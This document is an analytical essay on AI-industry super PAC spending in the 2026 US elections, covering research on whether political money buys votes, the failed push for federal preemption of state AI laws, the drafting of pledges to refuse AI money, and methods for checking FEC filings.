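*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found the opposite. It compared firms after close special elections and found that those that had backed winners gained 1.7 to 6.8 percent in value relative to those that had backed losers. Special elections happen at unusual times, which makes the market's reaction easier to isolate, but there are few of them, so the larger study deserves more weight.

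Even so, 0.3 percent can be a lot of money. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, and 0.3 percent of that is $3 billion. The share-price studies are also a poor guide to AI super PACs because they mostly measure contributions from corporate PACs, which the law caps. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, from a trade association for such PACs, argues that a gift would have to buy access, the access would have to change behavior, and the behavior would have to become policy, which is "asking a lot of $10,000 per election cycle." Leading the Future spent about 800 times that against Bores alone. The network also wants a national law that would help the whole industry, and comparing firms that backed winners with firms that backed losers could easily miss a benefit that both groups receive.

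Research on votes is more contested. Kalla and Broockman cite a survey of the field by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), which found that more than three-quarters of the empirical work on campaign money was inconclusive or reached contrary results. More recently, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Break Everything*, studied crypto money and the votes of 212 House Democrats on the GENIUS Act, which 102 House Democrats supported. For each member, they added direct contributions from crypto donors to super PAC spending in the member's favor, then subtracted spending against the member. After controlling for ideology and the district's income and ethnic makeup, they found that each additional $1,000 was associated with 0.2 percent higher odds of a yes vote.

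For a member who received $100,000, that means about 22 percent higher odds of voting yes, enough to raise an even chance to 55 percent. Four in five of the Democrats received less, and more than half received under $10,000, so the estimated effect was tiny for most of them. The money may not have caused the difference at all, because crypto donors could have chosen Democrats who already liked crypto, which a general measure of ideology would not fully capture.

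An earlier study by some of the same researchers is less open to this objection. It examined which of the Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 later voted to weaken the law. Each additional $100,000 from the industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of switching. Donors may still have picked out members who were about to switch, but all of these members had initially backed the reforms. Paul Jorgensen, who worked on both studies, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that AI super PACs' efforts would "certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote," though his research supports something closer to "probably."

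These findings conflict less than they seem to. A member of Congress risks very little by meeting a donor for half an hour but may lose the seat over a vote that angers constituents, so money should buy meetings more easily than votes. One member's vote also rarely decides whether a bill passes, so a donor could win over several members without any change in the law or in the company's share price. Money should change votes most often on technical questions that few voters follow, such as stablecoins or the details of bank regulation. AI policy used to be one of those questions, but it is now much more prominent.

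### What became of preemption

Preemption, the federal override of state AI laws that Leading the Future wants, is the best test of the industry's power over Congress, and it has failed repeatedly. In the summer of 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, forced a vote to remove it, and the Senate voted 99–1 for removal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. That November, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) announced its opposition after a large majority of its members voted against it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported in December that the final bill left preemption out.

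Trump then signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework changed no law by itself. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that offered more in exchange for limiting state laws. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still found no consensus in Congress and reported that Trump opposed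 regulation.

The industry's money has not won it the law it wants most, federal preemption of state AI laws. But the Senate's 99–1 vote came before Leading the Future existed, and the network had barely begun to spend when preemption was left out of the defense bill. Those defeats show that ordinary lobbying failed, not how members will behave after seeing what happened to Bores. The new members whom the networks helped elect cannot vote until January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the Democrats' victory, but that the new Congress could produce a federal standard. The terms of that standard would be better evidence of the money's influence than anything that happened in 2025.

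The networks' attacks have not silenced Congress either. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found broader willingness to regulate. This counts against the idea that fear has spread throughout Congress. The attacks could still have a quieter effect, because a member can introduce a strong bill and later let it die in committee. Inaction also suits companies that want few federal rules, although it leaves in place the state laws that Leading the Future wants to override.

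The behavior of the politicians the networks have helped is hard to interpret. Some disagree with their backers, as Alex Mealer does on preemption. Josh Gottheimer, the New Jersey Democrat whom Public First Action praised in ads, co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group that Carson leads, pressed the commission to oppose preemption. In *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, the group said it had gathered more than 3,000 petitions from the three co-chairs' districts. If Gottheimer opposes preemption, nobody will be able to tell whether the ads, the petitions or his own judgment decided it. Another co-chair, Ted Lieu of California, told CNBC that both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing," which leaves room for a deal that includes federal safeguards, and Carson has said much the same.

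### Donors who support people who already agree

The simplest alternative explanation is that donors find politicians who already share their views and help them win. Spenkuch made this point to Kellogg Insight (2017) about energy companies that had given to Trump, who had championed their industry from the start of his candidacy. "What we don't know is what would have happened if these corporations hadn't donated," he said. The same caution applies to crypto. The Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* reports that industry executives gave $85,300 to Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who co-sponsored the GENIUS Act, but she had been one of crypto's best-known supporters for years. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do," so a donation would probably not make him more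 supportive.

This explanation weakens the claim that donors buy votes. But donors still gain influence by helping their friends into office, because that changes what Congress does even if none of those friends ever changes their mind. An ambitious candidate with no firm views on AI can also see which positions bring support, adopt one before any money arrives, and then appear to have held it all along. Voters can guard against this by asking candidates about preemption and safety testing before the networks choose sides, and comparing the answers with later votes.

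The donors reply that they are taking part in a lawful debate about an important technology. Leading the Future's leaders present their goals as economic growth, national security and global leadership, according to the Future Caucus. Many other interests spend on elections to promote their views, and Congress needs to hear from people who understand AI. The reply is convincing when a network argues its case in public, as Vlasto and Carson both do in interviews, but much weaker when the money pays for ads on unrelated subjects. For example, Fairshake's ads about factory jobs gave Ohio viewers no chance to judge its views on crypto.

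## Writing a pledge and getting politicians to sign it

Ocasio-Cortez called for a pledge but did not write one, though older texts could serve as models. Politicians have signed pledges to refuse fossil fuel money since at least 2015. Many Democrats refuse money from corporate PACs, and a campaign called No Big Tech Money has published detailed rules for refusing money from the largest technology companies. In 2026, the organizers of the ChatGPT boycott added a pledge against Leading the Future. The requirements differ widely, and a donation that breaks one set is often acceptable under the others.

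### Naming the donors

The No Big Tech Money Project asks candidates to refuse contributions from the PACs, executives and lobbyists of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. According to the project's FAQ, the list comes from an antitrust bill. The bill covers online platforms that have at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users, have more than $550 billion in market value or US sales, and are a "critical trading partner" for the businesses that use them. The list suits a campaign against monopolies, but it is a poor definition of AI money because it includes Meta and omits OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, where most of the biggest AI donors of 2026 work.

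The rules also define an executive very narrowly, as an officer whom a company must name in its annual filings. These are usually the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the next three highest earners, or about 25 people across the five companies. This makes the definition easy to apply, because a campaign treasurer can copy the names from the filings. But venture capital firms like Andreessen Horowitz do not publish such filings, and the definition leaves out directors, such as Marc Andreessen at Meta. The definition of a lobbyist is much wider and includes anyone at an outside firm who is registered to lobby for even one of the five companies.

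A drafter can instead describe an industry. Signers of the No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge promise to refuse any gift above $200 from "oil, gas, & coal industry executives, lobbyists, and PACs." This wording covers new oil companies without anyone updating a list. It works because people can usually agree on what an oil company is, which they cannot yet do for AI companies.

Taken literally, a promise to refuse money from AI companies gives up nothing that a candidate could legally accept, because federal law already forbids companies to give their own funds to candidates. An earlier fossil fuel pledge had the same flaw. In 2015 *The Nation* persuaded three presidential candidates, including Bernie Sanders, to sign a promise to "neither solicit nor accept campaign contributions from any oil, gas, or coal company" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *3 Presidential Candidates Say 'No' To Fossil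 Fuel Funding*). The current fossil fuel pledge fixes this by naming the people and PACs through which the industry gives. Common Dreams (2018) stressed that it covers individual executives, lobbyists and front groups as well as corporate PACs.

The usual promise to refuse corporate PAC money avoids the problem of defining an industry, because it covers every company's PAC. It is also popular. After the November election, End Citizens United's *No Corporate PAC Democrats* listed 25 senators and 74 House members, including those about to take office, the most since the group began tracking the promise in 2018. But a candidate who makes this promise can still take personal donations from a company's employees, and the company's PAC can still give to the candidate's party (Fortune, 2019). Most of the large AI donations of 2026 did not come from corporate PACs, so the promise would have stopped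 very little of the money that worried Ocasio-Cortez.

A pledge that names one group, as QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* does with Leading the Future, can go out of date within months. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while PACs that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. The network had also started a super PAC called Building the Future to promote data centers, and it spent $400,000 on a race in South Carolina. A politician who had promised to reject Leading the Future could claim that Building the Future was a different group.

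Donors can also create new groups on purpose. Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, argues that the pro-Israel group AIPAC turned to shell PACs once many candidates began refusing its money. A pledge against a named group should therefore cover the committees it funds and any successor.

### Which gifts count, and how large they must be

The No Big Tech Money rules apply to a candidate's campaign, and End Citizens United describes its signers as refusing corporate PAC money "for their campaigns." Neither text clearly covers leadership PACs, so a member of Congress could deposit a technology company's check in one without breaking the wording of either pledge. Adding "or any other committee I control" would close this gap.

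Both industry pledges ignore gifts of $200 or less, probably for practical reasons. Federal campaigns must publish the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, so outsiders can check the larger gifts. Ignoring the smaller ones also saves a campaign from researching every small donor. But the pledges refer to contributions over $200, while the disclosure rule counts a donor's total. An executive could give $150 on 23 occasions, for a total of $3,450, without making a contribution over $200. The threshold should apply to everything a person gives in an election.

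The No Big Tech Money rules deliberately exempt donations of any size from ordinary employees, on the grounds that these do not send the same political signal as an executive's donations. An engineer at Google can therefore give a signer the full $3,500.

None of these texts deals with money that comes through the party. A candidate could refuse all party support, but would then give up mostly unobjectionable money to avoid a small share from AI donors. It makes more sense to ask the party to change its rules, although parties can change them back. In August 2018 the Democratic National Committee dropped a ban on fossil fuel contributions, and Common Dreams responded by urging individual Democrats to sign the No Fossil Fuel Money pledge.

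### When the promise starts and ends

Under the No Big Tech Money rules, the pledge covers only donations received after a candidate signs. A candidate could deposit an executive's check on Monday, sign on Tuesday and keep the money. This leniency is defensible because campaigns may have already spent old donations, and having to refund thousands of dollars gives candidates a reason not to sign. But voters who hear that a candidate refuses AI money will assume the campaign isn't using any. A reasonable compromise is to require candidates to return donations for the current election and let them keep older ones.

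Under the same rules, signing is a commitment for life, even if the signer loses or runs for a different office. Other promises are vaguer about when they end. Representative Emily Randall, a Washington Democrat, took no corporate PAC money during six years in her state's legislature or in her first campaign for Congress, but began accepting it immediately after she won in 2024. *The struggle of being a no-corporate-PAC-money Democrat* (González and Goba, 2026) reports her reasoning that her seat was now safe and that her job was to raise money for colleagues in close races. Accepting the money would have broken a lifetime pledge, but not a promise to run only her first campaign without it.

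A pledge that lasts until the signer publicly withdraws it would be more realistic than a permanent one, because few politicians can foresee the next twenty years of campaign finance. A permanent promise may sound more impressive, but with a public withdrawal rule, voters would at least learn of a change of mind before the signer accepted AI money.

### Outside support and broken promises

The two industry pledges and the corporate PAC promise don't commit signers to saying anything about a super PAC's advertisements. The Bleeding the Future campaign, however, is mainly about outside spending. Its Action Network petition calls on politicians to reject all funding from Leading the Future and to publicly condemn the group's attempts to undermine AI laws. The condemnation matters more than the refusal of funding, because super PACs cannot give to candidates.

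Sanders and five Democratic senators suggested a broader version in the spring of 2026. They wrote to party leaders that every Democratic candidate should have to sign a pledge opposing super PAC spending by billionaires and corporations on the candidate's behalf in primaries, according to Common Dreams (2026). The much older People's Pledge asks rival candidates to act together. The American Prospect (2026) describes it as an attempt to use public attention against super PACs.

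The penalties for breaking a pledge are mild. The No Big Tech Money coalition does not monitor signers' donations. If someone reports a forbidden gift and the coalition confirms it, the candidate has a week to return the money, and the coalition removes anyone who refuses from its list of signers. The candidate's campaign may instead give the same amount to an organization that opposes technology monopolies but does not belong to the coalition, a sensible restriction that keeps the coalition from profiting when it finds a violation. The fossil fuel campaign also begins by asking for the money back, but it may then hold the signer accountable more publicly, according to No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge's *Why The Pledge Matters*. Its website has a "Wall of Shame" for signers who broke the pledge.

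The senators' letter suggested that party committees enforce the pledge by withholding endorsements. Losing an endorsement could hurt a candidate more than being removed from an advocacy group's website, but party leaders would be punishing their own candidates, some of whom they might need to win a majority.

### Six gifts under four pledges

The table below shows the differences using a hypothetical House candidate who receives six kinds of support. The No Fossil Fuel Money pledge would not apply to any of them as written, so the table replaces "oil, gas, & coal" with "AI" and keeps the rest of the pledge's wording.

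| Invented support | No Big Tech Money | No Fossil Fuel Money, reworded for AI | No corporate PAC money | Bleeding the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 from a Google engineer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $3,500 from the chief executive of Google's parent company | Barred | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| $5,000 from Google's PAC | Barred | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
| $3,500 from a venture capitalist who funds Leading the Future | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
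| $5,000 from a party committee that AI donors support | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $1 million in advertisements by Leading the Future | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Candidate must reject the support |

The No Big Tech Money pledge would allow all three gifts if the engineer, the chief executive and the PAC were OpenAI's instead of Google's. It is unclear whether the reworded fossil fuel pledge covers the venture capitalist, because someone who invests in AI companies may not count as an "AI industry executive."

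A candidate could combine the strongest parts of these texts and fill their gaps with something like this:

> I will not accept more than $200 in total per election, for my campaign or any other committee I control, from any PAC, executive, director, partner or registered lobbyist of the AI companies and investment funds on the attached list, or from their spouses. I will return larger gifts from these donors for the current election within a week of signing, and any later ones within a week of discovering them. If a group that I know these donors fund spends money to help elect me, I will publicly reject its support. This promise lasts until I publicly withdraw it.

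The text mentions spouses because Anna Brockman gave Leading the Future as much as her husband did. In the example, the pledge would bar the gifts from the chief executive, the PAC and the venture capitalist, and it would require the candidate to reject the advertisements. It would allow the engineer's $100 and the party's money. Somebody independent of the candidate would have to maintain the list and decide whether Anthropic belongs on it.

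A stricter pledge will probably attract fewer signers, particularly among candidates who already have AI money. The promise to refuse corporate PAC money may be popular partly because it still lets candidates accept so much other money.

### The AI Pact is a different kind of promise

In August 2026 another group, an offshoot of the Political Integrity Project, launched the AI Pact. The Political Integrity Project opposes the influence of money in politics, but the pact's five promises are about policy and don't limit whose donations a candidate may accept. Signers agree, among other things, to support mandatory safety reviews for AI models, an AI dividend for workers, and the right of consumers and companies to sue over harms that models cause. They also promise to support bans on tax breaks, backroom deals and excessive energy use for data centers.

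More than 15 candidates had signed the pact by the time news outlets covered its launch. One was Justin Pearson, the Tennessee Democrat who had enthusiastically answered Ocasio-Cortez's call in March. The pact commits him to supporting certain laws but does not stop him from accepting donations from AI executives. Will Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat who also signed, is separately on End Citizens United's list of members who refuse corporate PAC money.

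A single pledge can cover both the money candidates accept and the laws they support. End Citizens United's anti-corruption pledge asks signers to refuse corporate PAC donations and to support laws that would reveal the donors behind dark money. Asking for both reduces the number of signatures, since a candidate may accept one commitment but not the other, but it lets voters check both the candidate's donations and votes.

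### How the idea spread

Andrabi, the communications director of the progressive group Justice Democrats, made the same argument two days before Ocasio-Cortez's 2026 post, urging the left to oppose all AI super PACs, including those that Anthropic supports. His main example was a North Carolina primary in which Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network, spent more than $1.6 million in the final week to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat Nida Allam. Justice Democrats had backed Allam, so Andrabi had his own grievance, but he was right that a campaign against Leading the Future alone would not have addressed this spending.

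Other campaigners focused on Leading the Future. On April 15 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organizations asked five House Democrats to disavow the network's recent endorsement, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). The five were Yvette Clarke, Josh Gottheimer, Jimmy Gomez, Sam Liccardo and Suhas Subramanyam. The letter (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) described the group as funded by Donald Trump's biggest backers, an argument aimed at Democrats. The request was narrow because it covered only Leading the Future. Public First Action, the rival network, had praised Gottheimer in its advertisements, so he could have disavowed Leading the Future and still had Public First Action's help.

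Sanders attacked super PACs in general and singled out AI money as a leading example. In their letter, he and the five senators wrote that the AI industry had already spent over $185 million that year. They probably confused money raised with money spent, since AI super PACs had spent only $79 million on congressional races by the election. On May 20, Sanders and Representative Summer Lee introduced a bill to limit each person's contributions to a super PAC to $5,000, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Lee to Introduce Bill to Abolish Super PACs*. Unlike a pledge, the limit would be legally binding. Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* reported around the same time that Sanders was calling on Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. In August he asked party leaders to ban all super PAC spending in primaries, Common Dreams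 reported. The Democratic National Committee had a dark money pledge by late November, according to Common Dreams' *Our Revolution Welcomes DNC Dark Money Pledge* (2026).

Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made the most direct appeals about AI money. In early August he told the television channel MS NOW that Democrats should reject support from Leading the Future, and he predicted that the group would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today." He said Democrats should win over voters "even if it means we don't win over all the money." The same day, Common Dreams reported, he introduced a bill with Foushee and one other partner to tax large AI companies and fund jobs for displaced workers. Andrabi had accused any candidate backed by AI super PACs of complicity in Trump's warmongering, but Casar objected to donors who oppose regulation, and Foushee's support had come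 from donors who favor it.

Casar repeated the appeal on September 30, after *The New York Times* reported that Greg Brockman had no plans to give Leading the Future more money. Brockman had written to OpenAI's staff in June that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company. Casar said "the pressure is working" and told Democrats to "reject AI billionaires' money," according to Johnson (2026), in *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. Casar's August appeal cannot have prompted Brockman's June message, but earlier pressure from boycotters and OpenAI's own employees may have. Casar's new phrase was broader than his old one, because "AI billionaires" seems to include Anthropic's founders.

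Protesters made the demand too. *Elected Officials Face Reckoning Over Their Collusion With Big AI* (Jordan and Armas, 2026) describes dozens of rallies during the August recess at which more than a thousand people told politicians to "dump Big Tech." Many were mainly protesting local data centers. But in Union County, New Jersey, marchers criticized Representative Tom Kean Jr., a Republican, for taking thousands of dollars from technology companies involved in AI.

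### Who signed

The older campaigns show how organizers collect signatures. A candidate who takes the fossil fuel pledge must post or send in a photo or video of the signing, or a graphic containing the full text, and then fill out a form, according to the No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition's *Submission Form*. Publishing the full text makes it harder for the signer to claim later that the promise covered less. Politicians at all levels of government have signed, but the campaign's own counts differ. Its home page gives 4,896 signers, while No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge's *History of the Pledge* gives more than 5,400 at the start of the 2026 elections.

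Bleeding the Future was much newer but had the support of a broad coalition of more than 50 organizations, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United. By mid-September its signers included Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Casar, Representative Pat Ryan of New York, and two House candidates, Angela Gonzales-Torres in California and Tom Perriello in Virginia. Markey, Casar and Ryan had already promised to refuse corporate PAC money. Perriello's statement praised AI developers who ask politicians to take the technology's risks seriously, which fits a pledge against one network better than one against the whole industry.

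Ocasio-Cortez does not appear to have signed a written pledge about AI money. She signed the No Fossil Fuel Money pledge during her first campaign for Congress, and she is on End Citizens United's list. Under these promises, she would have to refuse a check from Google's PAC but could keep $3,500 from the head of an AI company. In her post, she therefore asked other politicians for more than she seems to have promised in writing, though she may well refuse such checks anyway.

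No Republican appears to have signed any of the 2026 texts either. All of the AI Pact's early signers were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska, though its organizers said they would welcome Republicans. Bleeding the Future made little effort to attract them. Its website attacks Leading the Future as a project of "Trump megadonors," and Markey's statement refers to "MAGA tech oligarchs," language few Republicans could endorse. This was a missed opportunity, because Leading the Future supports Republicans too, and some of them, such as Josh Hawley, share the campaign's hostility to the industry.

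The pledge would have meant most coming from politicians whom Leading the Future was already helping. By early August the network had endorsed Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, and spent more than $1 million to support him. The early signers that Bleeding the Future featured did not include Torres or any of the five Democrats who received the April letter. Markey and Casar both want strict AI laws, so the network had little reason to support them.

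## Screening donations and checking that a pledge is kept

Keeping a pledge against AI money is mostly clerical work. The campaign has to identify which of its donors have ties to the industry, and outsiders who doubt the result have to be able to repeat the screening from public records. Both depend on what donors write about themselves on a form.

### Screening donors inside a campaign

Federal law requires a campaign to ask for the employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200 in an election cycle, and to ask again if the donor leaves these blank. Asking every donor is easier, because someone who gives $50 today may give $500 next month.

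The treasurer then compares the employers with the pledge's list of companies. Donors type their own answers, so the list needs to include subsidiaries, old names and likely misspellings. *Election Contributions*, a page from Quiver Quantitative, which sells data to investors, lists employees of Google's parent company under both "Alphabet Inc." and "Alphabet, Inc.", sometimes without the final period. The page shows only about $44,000 in employee donations, which is suspiciously low for a company of that size, and almost certainly omits employees who wrote "Google."

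Donors' occupations help separate executives from ordinary employees, whose money most campaigns can reasonably accept. But some AI companies give junior and very senior researchers the same title, "member of technical staff," so the treasurer may have to look up anyone who gives a large amount. The exemption for ordinary employees matters more for AI than for most industries. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that employees of the leading AI developers give enough directly to campaigns that their money could help decide congressional races.

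Screening for investors and spouses requires a list of people as well as companies. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and supports Leading the Future, now runs a venture capital firm, so a search for Palantir employees would miss him. A spouse may truthfully report having no employer. A shared surname or home address is a reason to call the donor and ask, but it isn't proof by itself.

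No campaign will catch every forbidden contribution, and the older pledges allow for this. Signers of the No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge, for example, adopt a policy to "not knowingly accept" such contributions. That wording is fair to a campaign that makes an honest mistake, but it also protects a campaign that never checks its donors. An AI pledge should add a duty to check, such as a weekly review of every donor whose total has passed the threshold.

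Even careful screening can miss some donations. Ocasio-Cortez refuses money from lobbyists, but according to OpenSecrets' *Does AOC's massive fundraising indicate she's going to run for higher office?* (2025), her campaign accepted a few of their donations because nothing clearly identified the donors as lobbyists. The campaign refunded the money after someone pointed this out.

A campaign that finds a donation its pledge forbids can refund it or give the same amount to charity. A refund undoes the contribution, but the donor can then give the money to a super PAC. Giving to charity keeps the money out of politics, but the original contribution stays on the record, and trackers will keep counting it. A refund makes more sense for a recent check, while giving to charity suits donations from past elections that the campaign spent long ago.

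### The donations linked to Palantir

In early 2026, several Democrats came under pressure to give up money from people at Palantir, whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Wright reported on three of these Democrats for CNN in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*.

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the front-runner in the Democratic primary for an Illinois Senate seat, had received just over $29,000 since 2015 from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, including $7,000 in 2025. When Juliana Stratton, one of his rivals, raised the subject in a debate, Krishnamoorthi replied that "when it came to my attention," his campaign had donated the money to migrant rights groups in Illinois. He spoke of a single donation, so it isn't clear whether he gave away the whole $29,000.

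Senator John Hickenlooper and Representative Jason Crow of Colorado, where Palantir had its headquarters, had accepted money from the company's employees for years. After *The Colorado Sun* repeatedly asked about their fundraising records, both said they would make up for accepting the money by donating tens of thousands of dollars to groups that defend immigrants' rights.

Both Colorado Democrats are on End Citizens United's list of members who refuse corporate PAC money. They could keep that promise and still accept the Palantir donations, because the money came from individuals. A pledge covering executives would have ruled out Sankar's $7,000 if its list of AI companies included Palantir. It would have ruled out only part of the Colorado money, since some of the employees who gave were probably not senior.

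Hickenlooper and Crow had been receiving the donations for years but acted only after a newspaper asked. This suggests that outside checking works, at least where a local newspaper is persistent. Krishnamoorthi said he had already given the money away by the time of the debate, but he did not say how he had learned of the donation. However, the complaint was about Palantir's work for ICE, and the same politicians might have felt much less pressure over a check from a company that only makes chatbots.

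Donor lists can also easily be wrong. CNN corrected its story to say that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors. Months later, Common Dreams still named Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, as one of the network's principal backers. A campaign that copied its list from news stories could have refused Karp's money because of a donation he never made, though it might have had other reasons to refuse it.

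### How refused money still arrives

*How Corporate PAC Money Gets to Democrats Who Swore It Off* (Kalra, 2026), published by the news site NOTUS in August 2026, found that many Democrats who refuse corporate PAC money, especially those in the closest races, rely on contributions from other members' leadership PACs. Many of those PACs receive significant sums from corporate PACs. A company's PAC can therefore give to a party leader's PAC, which gives to a candidate who would not accept money directly from the company's PAC. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, a co-founder of the Political Integrity Project, told NOTUS that the practice was "an issue."

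The three top House Democrats, Hakeem Jeffries, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar, all have leadership PACs that support candidates in swing districts. Between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, corporate PACs gave $1.42 million to Aguilar's campaign, $1.32 million to Jeffries's and $1.11 million to Clark's, according to *Jeffries and Aguilar Top House Democrats in Corporate PAC Cash* (Shaw, 2026). These figures exclude the leadership PACs, so they don't show how much corporate money reached candidates who had pledged to refuse it.

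Accepting such a contribution does not always break a pledge, because the usual pledge covers checks from corporate PACs, and a leader's PAC is not one. A leader's PAC also mixes company money with money from unions and individuals, so nobody can say which dollars reached which candidate. Still, a signer could refuse the contribution without much financial harm, since a multicandidate leadership PAC can give a candidate at most $10,000 across the primary and general elections. Losing the party leader's goodwill may do more harm.

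AI money can also reach candidates through joint fundraising committees. A donor writes one large check to such a committee, which divides it among several candidates and party committees within the limits for each. Tech Influence Watch counts $3.9 million from AI donors to Grow the Majority, a joint committee that House Speaker Mike Johnson leads for House Republicans. It also lists $703,400 to the Democrats' Senate committee and $612,925 to their House committee. Those two party committees raise far more than that in a normal election cycle, so AI donors supplied only a small part of the help the committees gave to any candidate.

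Joint fundraising is the easiest of these routes to monitor and control because the candidate agrees to take part. A signer can refuse to join unless the committee applies the pledge's list to the candidate's share. The campaign's filing must also name the original donors behind that share. A signer has no such control over party money and can do little beyond asking the party to adopt the same rule.

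### Breaches of the fossil fuel pledge

The campaign against fossil fuel money provides the best record of what happens when signers break a pledge. No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge's *Who's broken the pledge?* names 23 politicians whom the organizers removed from the list, less than 0.5 percent of all signers. The organizers say Representatives Troy Carter (Louisiana) and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez (Washington) took tens of thousands of dollars in oil money, and Jake Auchincloss (Massachusetts) took thousands from oil and gas.

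That rate is probably too low because it includes only breaches that somebody noticed, and few people read the filings of the many signers who ran for state or local office. Other signers may never have been offered money by an oil company.

Of the 23 entries, 11 list money from three utilities as the organizers' reason, including eight for Dominion Energy. The pledge covers companies whose primary business is extracting, processing, distributing or selling oil, gas or coal, and a signer could argue that a power company mainly sells electricity. Signers of an AI pledge could make this kind of argument more easily, because many large companies build AI without making it their main business. A published list of covered companies would settle such disputes before anyone accepts a donation.

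Some cases were more complicated than a politician accepting a forbidden donation. The organizers removed Rusty Hicks, the chair of the California Democratic Party, for ensuring that the party could keep taking oil money. Kelda Roys withdrew from the pledge after accepting a fossil fuel contribution. The organizers say Debra Lekanoff claimed she had never signed, although they had pictures of her doing so. Asking signers for a photograph gave the organizers evidence in that case.

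Removal and public shaming do not appear to have deterred some politicians from taking fossil fuel money. Beto O'Rourke, for instance, resumed taking it when he ran for governor of Texas. Persistent questioning worked better in at least one case. The No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge campaign says that a 2020 presidential primary candidate broke the pledge but signed it again after repeated pressure at town hall meetings. That candidate needed the votes of people who cared about the promise, whereas a state legislator in a safe seat often does not need those votes.

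### Which filings to open

Anyone can check a federal candidate for free on the FEC's website. The candidate's own reports should come first, because they show the money the candidate chose to keep. The committees that gave to the candidate come next, and outside spending last.

| Order | Filing | What it reveals | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate's Form 3, Schedule A | Donors above $200, with employer and occupation; gifts from PACs; transfers from joint committees | Mid-April, mid-July, mid-October and the end of January, with extra reports around elections |
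| 2 | Candidate's Form 3, Schedule B | Refunds, gifts to charity and other payments | In the same reports |
| 3 | Candidate's Form 6 | Gifts of $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election | Within 48 hours |
| 4 | Form 3X of leadership PACs and party committees | Who funded the groups that helped the candidate | Usually monthly or quarterly |
| 5 | Super PAC's Form 24 | Spending for or against the candidate | Within 24 or 48 hours |
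| 6 | Super PAC's Form 3X | The super PAC's donors | Usually monthly or quarterly |

A checker reading Form 3 should start with the summary page, which separates money from individuals, parties and other committees, and shows how much came from donors who gave too little for the campaign to name them. The checker can then go through the PACs one by one and search the named individuals for the companies and people on the pledge's list. If there is a match, the checker should look at Schedule B in later reports, since the campaign may already have returned the money.

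Campaigns normally correct their reports, so it is important to use the latest version of each one. ProPublica's *Alexandria Ocasio Cortez For Congress* shows that her campaign filed a new version of its second-quarter 2024 report in November and of its third-quarter report in December. The filings themselves are also safer to use than a summary of them. The same page gives her total receipts for the 2024 cycle as $1.16 million, although a single quarterly report listed below that figure shows $3.87 million.

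Donations made shortly before an election may not be disclosed until after it. The last regular report before the 2026 general election covered money received through October 14. If an AI executive gave a campaign $900 on October 20, the gift would first appear in a report due on December 3, a month after the election. A super PAC that received its first donation in late October could also advertise until election day and not name the donor until December.

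Small donations are also hard to check, because a campaign reports only a combined total for donors who have given $200 or less, without their names or employers. Online platforms such as ActBlue, which forward donations to Democratic candidates, file their own reports, so a patient researcher can trace some of these donations there. The missing details hardly matter for most pledges, because they don't cover small donations.

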